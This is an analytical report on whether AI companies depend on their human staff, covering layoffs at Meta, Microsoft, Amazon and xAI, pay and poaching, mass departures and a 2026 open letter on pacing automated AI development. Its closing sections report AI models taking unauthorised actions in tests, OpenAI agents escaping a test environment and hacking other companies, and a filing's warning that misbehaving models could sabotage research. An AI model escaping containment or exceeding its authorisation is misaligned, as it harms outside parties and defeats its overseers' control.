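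Meta then undid part of the restructuring by letting some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams. In a June memo, Zuckerberg admitted "mistakes" and promised that managers would oversee fewer people (Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). One new AI unit reportedly had up to 50 people per manager. In July, Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected, but he predicted improvement within three to six months.

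Meta's job cuts are some of the best public evidence on how replaceable staff are at a large AI company, because managers acted on a belief that AI could cover for missing staff and then partly reversed their decisions. It is hard to isolate the effect of the cuts, though, because Meta also moved engineers to new work and removed managers within the same few weeks, while morale was collapsing. A slower cut of the same size might have gone better. Today's AI agents are also stronger than those available in May.

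The other explanations account for part of what Meta did. Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priorities such as producing training data. It said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce and that its scenarios always included moving people to other jobs. The 7,000 role changes are consistent with a reorganisation, but they also show AI creating demand for human work that AI companies usually buy from contractors.

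Over-hiring explains Meta's earlier layoffs better than its 2026 ones. The company nearly doubled its workforce from about 45,000 people at the end of 2019 to 86,500 at the end of 2022, then cut it to 67,300 over the next year. By September 2026 the workforce had returned to just below that level. The 2026 cuts therefore reversed the hiring of 2024 and 2025, which came after Meta's "year of efficiency" and when generative AI was already available.

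Zuckerberg's reason for calling off the November round, hours before the May layoffs began, is less certain. By then, employees were in open revolt. Reuters had reported the planned cuts, and Meta had installed software that recorded US employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train its agents. Many staff believed they were training their own replacements. Favourable answers in Meta's internal survey fell from 74% to 55%. Meta had also received the disappointing data on agents, and some investors were questioning its AI spending. Reuters could not determine which of these changed his mind.

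The episode therefore only suggests that staff had leverage. The keystroke tracking is somewhat stronger evidence, since employees objected to it loudly and Meta later paused it. The May layoffs went ahead despite the protests and the bad data.

### Cuts inside the AI teams

Most of the people Meta laid off in 2026 did not build AI models. The layoffs at Meta and xAI in autumn 2025 affected staff whose work was more closely related to building them.

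In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 of the roughly 3,600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI unit. The cuts affected its long-standing research group, AI product teams and infrastructure staff. TBD Lab, the new group responsible for Meta's most advanced models, lost no jobs and kept hiring. The unit's head, Alexandr Wang, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The continued hiring supports his explanation that this was a reorganisation. Meta was making very high offers to other researchers at the same time, which would have been unlikely if it thought AI could do its researchers' work.

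Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, in the third quarter of 2026. Evidently it did not need the 600 people, or at least not those particular people once it had hired others. Their departure is weak evidence about whether Meta needs researchers in general.

In the same month, Meta told employees who review its products for privacy and other risks that it needed fewer of them because a more consistent and automated process had replaced many manual reviews. This is stronger evidence of replacement than anything about the much larger cut in the AI unit, because Meta named automation as the reason and the jobs consisted largely of the task it had automated. However, the evidence concerns a supporting function.

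xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 data annotators in September 2025, a third of its annotation team, as Business Insider reported. These generalists labelled and explained material on many subjects to train the chatbot Grok. In the days before, managers had given staff tests to sort them by skill. xAI said it would reduce general roles and increase its specialist annotators tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine.

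AI may have replaced some of the simpler labelling, but xAI's stated plan was to replace generalists with specialists. If a company replaces 500 generalists with 100 specialists at five times the pay, the headcount falls by 80% but the wage bill stays the same.

### Microsoft's shrinking product teams

Microsoft's annual filings break down its workforce by function. The figures below come from GeekWire (2025) and the company's 2026 filing, with those for 2024 calculated from the reported changes.

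| Microsoft employees, end of June | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product research and development | 81,000 | 80,000 | 77,000 |
| Operations | 86,000 | 89,000 | 89,000 |
| Sales and marketing | 45,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 |
| General and administration | 16,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 |
| Total | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 |

Much of what the press reported as shrinkage at Microsoft was turnover. The company laid off 9,000 people in July 2025, at the start of its 2026 financial year, but its headcount was only 5,000 lower at the end of that year. Apart from those layoffs, it hired about 4,000 more people than left. In the previous financial year, it dismissed thousands of people and ended with the same headcount it started with.

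One would expect AI to reduce employment first in product research and development, since it includes most of the programmers. Employment there fell by 4,000, or 5%, in two years. Bloomberg found that software engineers made up more than 40% of the roughly 2,000 people Microsoft laid off in its home state of Washington in May 2025. Engineers probably made up a large share of its staff there to begin with, so the figure may not be a sign of automation.

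While these jobs disappeared, revenue rose 18% to $331.8 billion. Revenue per employee rose by about a fifth, from $1.24 million to $1.49 million. Almost all of that increase came from higher sales, since revenue per employee would still have reached $1.46 million if headcount had stayed at 228,000.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, linked a 10% rise in operating expenses to investment in research and development computing, talent and data. The company had fewer people developing products and was spending more on computing for that work. This is consistent with AI taking over some of the work, but larger training runs could also explain the higher spending, and Microsoft may have paid for the computers by leaving some jobs unfilled.

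Microsoft's cuts of July 2026 covered 4,800 jobs, including 1,600 at Xbox, where another 1,600 are to follow by mid-2027, according to ABC News' *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers* (2026). The head of Xbox told staff that "our business today is not healthy" and blamed weak results from Game Pass, its subscription service, and competition from small studios as well as large publishers. Microsoft had also taken on thousands of people when it bought the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023. These factors can explain the Xbox layoffs without any reduction in the labour needed to make a game.

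The other July cuts mostly affected the commercial business, which was reorganising. A few days earlier, Microsoft had announced the Frontier Company, a group of more than 6,000 people who help customers build AI systems at the customers' sites. Most of the group came from existing engineering and customer teams, and these transfers could distort next year's figures. If 3,000 people moved from product development to operations, which includes consulting, the filing would show a further 4% fall in development staff even though all 3,000 still worked at Microsoft as engineers.

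Microsoft has also moved people between jobs on a smaller scale. According to Coleman's memo, the company placed more than 4,000 employees in new roles over the previous year. The reorganisation explanation predicts redeployment on that scale, though a company might also move people because AI has taken over their old tasks.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written to staff that gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years, so many people took the October layoffs as the start of this. Days after announcing them, Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, saying that years of fast growth had left the company with too many people and layers.

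That is a mixture of over-hiring and reorganisation, and Reuters also reported that Amazon was correcting for its hiring in the pandemic. CNBC examined state notices covering about 4,700 of the October cuts and found that nearly 40% of those jobs were engineering jobs. An excess of managers alone would not explain that share. Amazon may have expected AI to let fewer engineers do the same work, or it may have closed projects to save money for data centres, on which it planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026.

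Google laid off 12,000 people in January 2023, its only very large cut. Since then it has relied mainly on smaller rounds of layoffs and offers of voluntary redundancy. In August 2025 it told staff that it had cut the number of small-team managers by 35% in a year, and that many of them had stayed on as ordinary team members. Its parent company's workforce nonetheless grew by about 7,500 in 2025.

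AI's share of Google's new code roughly doubled in the year to autumn 2025, but the company's total headcount shows no sign of a fall in 2025. A rising share of AI-written code therefore does not necessarily lead to a smaller workforce, though Google's engineering staff may have shrunk while other departments grew.

### What layoffs save beside the cost of data centres

Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). It spent about $72 billion in 2025. Assuming an average employee costs Meta $400,000 a year, laying off 8,000 people saves $3.2 billion a year, or about 2% of 2026 capital spending. Even if AI did everyone's job, dismissing the remaining 66,775 employees would save $26.7 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of that spending and not enough to pay for the data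 centres.

Layoffs can still matter to a company that wants to reassure its investors. Companies spread the cost of buildings and equipment over the years those assets are in use. If Meta spread $140 billion evenly over seven years, its yearly costs would rise by $20 billion, and the layoffs would offset 16% of that. Its free cash flow in the third quarter, after capital spending of $34.9 billion, was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

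Data-centre spending is a plausible reason for a company to want savings, but it does not predict how large a cut will be. Alphabet raised capital spending from about $52 billion in 2024 to $91 billion in 2025 and hired thousands of people. Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in its 2025 financial year, Fortune reported, and its headcount did not change. Microsoft's capital spending was $41 billion in the June quarter of 2026 alone, and by then its workforce was shrinking slightly.

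A company can also spend the savings from layoffs on the employees who remain. If it cuts a team from ten people to eight and raises their pay by a quarter, its wage bill stays the same. It then has fewer employees but probably depends more on each of them.

### Whether companies credit AI truthfully

Companies that sell AI have a reason to attribute layoffs to it, since doing so advertises their product. Blaming AI can also sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales or poor planning. In February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman complained of "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

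Microsoft has repeatedly declined to link its job cuts to AI, and Coleman wrote in a memo that the roles eliminated in July 2026 were "not being replaced by AI". This denial deserves some weight because it goes against Microsoft's commercial interest in selling AI to businesses as a way to save labour. But the denial is narrow enough to be true even if AI let eight people do the work of ten and two lost their jobs, since no AI system would have taken over either role. Coleman also wrote that AI can now automate some of the tasks staff do every day.

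Meta had stronger reasons to stay silent. When Reuters reported in March 2026 that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its staff, the company called the report "speculative". Internal documents later showed that executives had been discussing cuts on that scale and that AI was central to the plan. Senior managers received talking points about preparing staff for roles that would "evolve". After the plan collapsed, Meta ran an advertisement about "betting on people". Speaking candidly could have made the revolt worse, and a company in that position may understate AI's part in its decisions for as long as it needs its remaining staff.

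A group of Meta workers allege in a lawsuit that the company used AI to select people for layoffs and disproportionately chose those on medical, parental or family leave, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* (2026). If this is true, AI took over part of a manager's decision, but that would not mean AI could do the work of the people it selected.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked large employers whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for their mass layoffs. The question is on the notice they must file with the state before the layoffs, and an employer that answers yes must specify the technology, such as AI or robots. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that about 160 companies had filed notices since the question was added and that none had answered yes. The companies included Amazon and the bank Goldman Sachs, both of which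 had publicly connected AI with needing fewer staff.

If 5% of those companies had cut jobs because of automation and all had answered honestly, the chance of seeing no yes at all would have been

$$0.95^{160}\approx 0.03\%$$

Either automation was the cause in well under 5% of cases, or companies with such cases answered no. It is impossible to tell which from the form. An employer that ticks the box risks bad publicity and gains nothing, and the wording allows it to honestly answer no when AI is one of several influences. A company that lays people off because it expects AI to do their work next year could also reasonably say that automation has not caused anything yet.

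That last case may be the most common. Jassy's memo and Project OT were both about what AI would do in the future. At Meta the layoffs came before the productivity gains, which then fell short. A job cut based on a forecast is evidence of whether a company's leaders think AI can replace staff, but it takes the following year's results to help show if they were right.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI kept hiring

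Anthropic and OpenAI use AI at least as heavily as these companies, but both grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Much of the difference comes from demand. If revenue grows by a factor *g* and revenue per employee by a factor *a*, the workforce changes by a factor of

$$\frac{g}{a}$$

The same AI tools could lead to layoffs at an established company and rapid hiring at a new one, depending on how fast each company's revenue grows. If revenue per employee doubled, a company whose revenue grew by 18%, as Microsoft's did, would need only 59% as many staff. A company whose revenue grew twelvefold, as Anthropic's did in the year to September 2026, would need six times as many.

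A company's age also affects its layoffs. Anthropic started only in 2021 and OpenAI was still small in early 2023, so neither had a pandemic hiring boom to reverse or decades of accumulated products and management layers. Microsoft has game studios and a large sales organisation, and Meta earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue from advertising. Layoffs in those businesses provide little evidence about the need for AI researchers, and neither does Anthropic's hiring of sales staff.

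A fairer comparison would use people doing the same work, such as pretraining researchers at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind. The only publicly known cut to a large AI unit was at Meta, where managers dismissed a sixth of the unit's staff while recruiting for the group that builds Meta's most advanced models.

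## Pay, poaching and mass departures

Pay and departures are more direct evidence of staff dependence than revenue per employee or the share of code written by AI, because they show how much a company will pay to hire or keep someone and what it can still do after people leave. In the same month that Meta cut 600 jobs in its AI unit, it hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, on a package that the Wall Street Journal said could be worth $1.5 billion.

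Average pay can mislead, because a company may depend heavily on a few people and very little on the rest. Suppose ten researchers earn $50 million each and 990 colleagues earn $300,000 each, for an average of $797,000. If the company dismissed all 990, the average would rise to $50 million.

Computing budgets help explain why a few researchers can be worth so much. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. A researcher whose decisions made that computing 1% more productive would have been worth about $188 million to the company, even if AI wrote all of their code. Top pay can therefore rise because companies spend more on computing, even if good researchers become no scarcer.

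### What Anthropic and OpenAI pay

Kabir reported that Anthropic's employees cost the company an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026. Dividing by average headcount instead of closing headcount would raise this to about $117,000.

OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 and totaled about 46% of its revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Google awarded about a sixth as much per person before its 2004 listing, adjusted for inflation. The table converts the 2025 and 2026 figures to monthly amounts.

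| Pay | Per person per month |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, all compensation | $107,000 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, stock only | $67,000 |
| OpenAI, 2025, stock only | $125,000 |
| Tulloch at Meta, reported maximum | $20.8 million |

Anthropic's stock pay was about 6% of its third-quarter revenue. Most of the difference from OpenAI's 46% comes from Anthropic's much higher revenue per employee, so pay as a share of revenue is a poor guide to how much a company depends on its staff.

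There seems to be no public figure for how much of Anthropic's stock pay came from its rising share price. If the price at which it granted stock had tripled while the number of shares per person stayed the same, two-thirds of the $1.07 billion would be due to the increase. Without it, the monthly cost per employee would have been about $62,000.

The recorded cost can also understate how strongly stock discourages people from leaving. If Anthropic gave a new employee $400,000 of stock in March 2025, to be earned over four years, it would record a cost of about $100,000 a year. By May 2026, investors' valuation of the company had risen nearly 16-fold. Even if new shares had diluted the award by a fifth, it would have been worth about $5 million, and the employee would lose well over $1 million for each year left unfinished.

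Stock that employees have already earned has the opposite effect, especially once they can sell it. After SpaceX's listing, roughly 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fortune (2026). People with that much money can afford to retire, start a rival company or resign over a decision they dislike. Palazzolo raised this possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. It is too early to tell whether an exodus will follow.

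### Meta's offers

Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025 put pressure on rivals to raise pay. Mark Zuckerberg offered some researchers and executives hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators. In August OpenAI responded by giving some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars.

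OpenAI also made its stock awards more attractive to recruits. Companies usually make new employees wait 12 months before they own any of their stock. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December, as Fortune (2025) reported. Someone with an award of $1.5 million a year who left after five months would previously have lost about $625,000 of stock, but would now keep it. The change helps OpenAI hire people but gives them less reason to stay through the first year, which suggests that recruitment was a more urgent problem than retention.

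These payments are strong evidence that Meta and OpenAI thought particular people were hard to replace, but weaker evidence that the companies were right. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, after many of the departures, although its staff must have done most of the work on the model before then.

Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, less than a year after joining. The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* cites a report that he waited to leave until Meta had launched Muse, its personal AI agent. His pay was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, if bonuses and stock paid out in full. Meta's spokesperson called the pay report "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to Gizmodo. If it was right and Tulloch earned the money evenly, he would have received at most about $230 million and given up the rest. Very high pay evidently could not keep him at Meta,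 and it is too early to know how much his departure has hurt the company.

### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. About 740, or 96% of staff, eventually signed. The signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman.

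Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him remained on the board.

An offer from Microsoft made the threat much more credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. According to the staff letter, Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for all of them. An employee who quits alone gives up pay and stock and probably changes nothing, but this offer let nearly the whole company move together. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so the group could have resumed much of its work fairly quickly. OpenAI's board would have kept the company's name and models but only about 30 of its staff.

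Because the board gave way, nobody measured how much output OpenAI would have lost. The board's decision does show that it had no acceptable substitute for the staff, which is evidence that they were hard to replace and had high leverage in 2023. Staff had financial reasons to sign as well as loyalty to Altman, because the crisis put at risk a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion.

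The staff were also acting on behalf of their chief executive against the board. They would find it harder to block a plan the chief executive wanted, because they would have to organise without the person best placed to negotiate jobs for them elsewhere. A company can also divide the opposition by rewarding the people it needs most.

Sutskever and Murati, two of OpenAI's most prominent technical leaders, left several months apart in 2024. The company had time to promote others, and it continued to release new models and increase its revenue. Their departures did far less damage than the threat of all staff leaving at once.

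### Windsurf's split in July 2025

Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool that competed with Cursor, lost its leaders and much of its research team in one day. On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's plan to buy the company for about $3 billion fell through. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers and engineers, around 40 people in all. Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology.

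Windsurf still had about 250 employees, its product, more than 350 business customers and annual recurring revenue of $82 million. The following Monday, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy what was left, reportedly for about $250 million.

| | Reported price | People | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deal | $2.4 billion | About 40 | $60 million |
| Cognition's purchase | $250 million | About 250 | $1 million |

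Cognition's price also included a working product and its customers, which makes the gap more striking. But Google's payment covered the licence and went partly to Windsurf's investors, so $60 million per recruit is not what Google thought each one was worth. The collapse of the first deal had also weakened the remaining company's negotiating position.

Three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of the people it had acquired and offered buyouts to the remaining 200 or so. It evidently thought it could run the product with far fewer people. In September it reported that the combined company's revenue from business customers had grown by more than 30% since the purchase, and in October it released a new coding model under the Windsurf name.

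Windsurf's product recovered almost immediately, though the company did not survive as an independent business. Cognition supplied new leaders, engineers and money. Windsurf had also relied heavily on models from larger companies such as Anthropic, whose researchers had not left. The case is good evidence that a product can survive the loss of its own research team if others keep improving the underlying technology, but a company that trains frontier models has no such supplier.

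### Departures from xAI and Thinking Machines Lab

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people. One left for OpenAI in 2024 and two more left in 2025. Three followed in the first six weeks of 2026, and by the end of March the other five had reportedly left too. Those who left included people who had led the company's engineering and much of its research.

xAI kept its data centres, its money and Musk. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, after the first two departures, so those two were not indispensable. Its recovery from the later departures is much less clear. Musk said in March 2026 that xAI had not been built properly the first time and was being rebuilt. By then it was part of SpaceX, which agreed in June to buy Anysphere and its roughly 700 employees. That purchase brought in many experienced people, but it would be odd to buy a company of that size if AI could simply take over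 from those who had left. In July, Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, still referred to "what is left of" xAI.

The departures may have been a result of xAI's difficulties as well as a cause. Researchers tend to leave a company that is falling behind, and a dissatisfied owner may push some of them out. If xAI was already doing badly when the founders left, comparing its models before and after their exit would exaggerate their contribution. Leaving also gave them no visible control over what Musk did next.

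Thinking Machines Lab lost co-founders to larger rivals. Meta tried to buy the company, and when Murati, its chief executive, refused, Zuckerberg approached its staff instead. In October 2025 the company confirmed that Tulloch, a co-founder, had left, citing personal reasons, according to CTech. In January 2026 two more co-founders, chief technology officer Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, and a senior researcher, Sam Schoenholz, went with them.

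Murati named Soumith Chintala technology chief the same day. The company continued to offer Tinker, a service for customising openly available AI models. In March Nvidia agreed to invest and to supply at least a gigawatt of computing systems, so the departures had not stopped the company from attracting money and chips. John Schulman, another co-founder, was still its chief scientist in July.

The company replaced its technology chief within hours, which restored its management structure but not necessarily its research. It had released few products, so outsiders cannot easily compare its progress before and after January. If it lost a project that was three months from completion, the public might not see the damage until much later, if at all.

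At all three companies, other people took over at least some of the work of those who left. The companies' recoveries therefore show something about how replaceable staff are in the job market, but very little about whether AI can replace AI researchers.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its share-sale filing, Anthropic warns investors about its reliance on people and on AI. Mowshowitz's account of the filing has a section titled "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", which echoes the slogan that OpenAI's staff posted during the 2023 crisis. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing also treats the reputation of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a business risk.

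Warnings about losing key people are weak evidence, because almost every technology company includes them in its prospectus as a legal precaution. The warnings about AI are less routine. Anthropic says its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that misbehaving models could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into its systems and future models, and that it could lose track of what is happening inside its own operations.

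Handing work to Claude may therefore make Anthropic less dependent on the people who write its code but more dependent on those who can tell when Claude's work is wrong. A company that lost those people might not notice the damage for some time.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. This is a statement of intent rather than a measurement, but it suggests that Anthropic's leaders expect to need less human work for each advance in their models, even while they pay heavily for people now.

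Mowshowitz concludes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would run Anthropic if enough of its founders left. Their departure could change who controls the company even if AI or other staff could do all their work.

### The open letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask the companies to slow down immediately. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September.

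Mowshowitz quotes a count of signatories at three companies, with staff totals from LinkedIn. Those totals are probably too high, since LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI is well above even the 8,000 people the company planned to have by the end of the year. The last column is instead based on the assumption of steady hiring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with OpenAI on course for 8,000.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of LinkedIn total | Share of estimated staff |
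|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | About 12% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | About 6% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | No estimate |

Even the higher estimates are far below the 96% who signed OpenAI's letter in 2023. But the July signatories included many senior people, whose departure could matter more than that of other staff. Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

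That support makes the letter a poor test of staff leverage. Nobody threatened to leave, and the companies could agree with the request without changing their plans. The signatories said they turned to the government because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

It is uncertain whether the letter led either company to change course. In September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to growing concern among staff. Both companies were investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests.

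The timing suggests the incidents mattered more, at least at OpenAI. On 21 July, a week before the letter, the company revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. Altman said this breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

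Anthropic's position also changed little. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as committing the company to let outside evaluators work inside it, and to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Staff pressure may have contributed to the commitment on evaluators, although Anthropic's leaders had their own reasons to support it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and urged others to consider whether to "call for different conditions". Two of Anthropic's research leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported some of Coxon's warnings while still working there. Their posts made the disagreement harder for the company to dismiss, but it still had the staff it needed to operate after one resignation.
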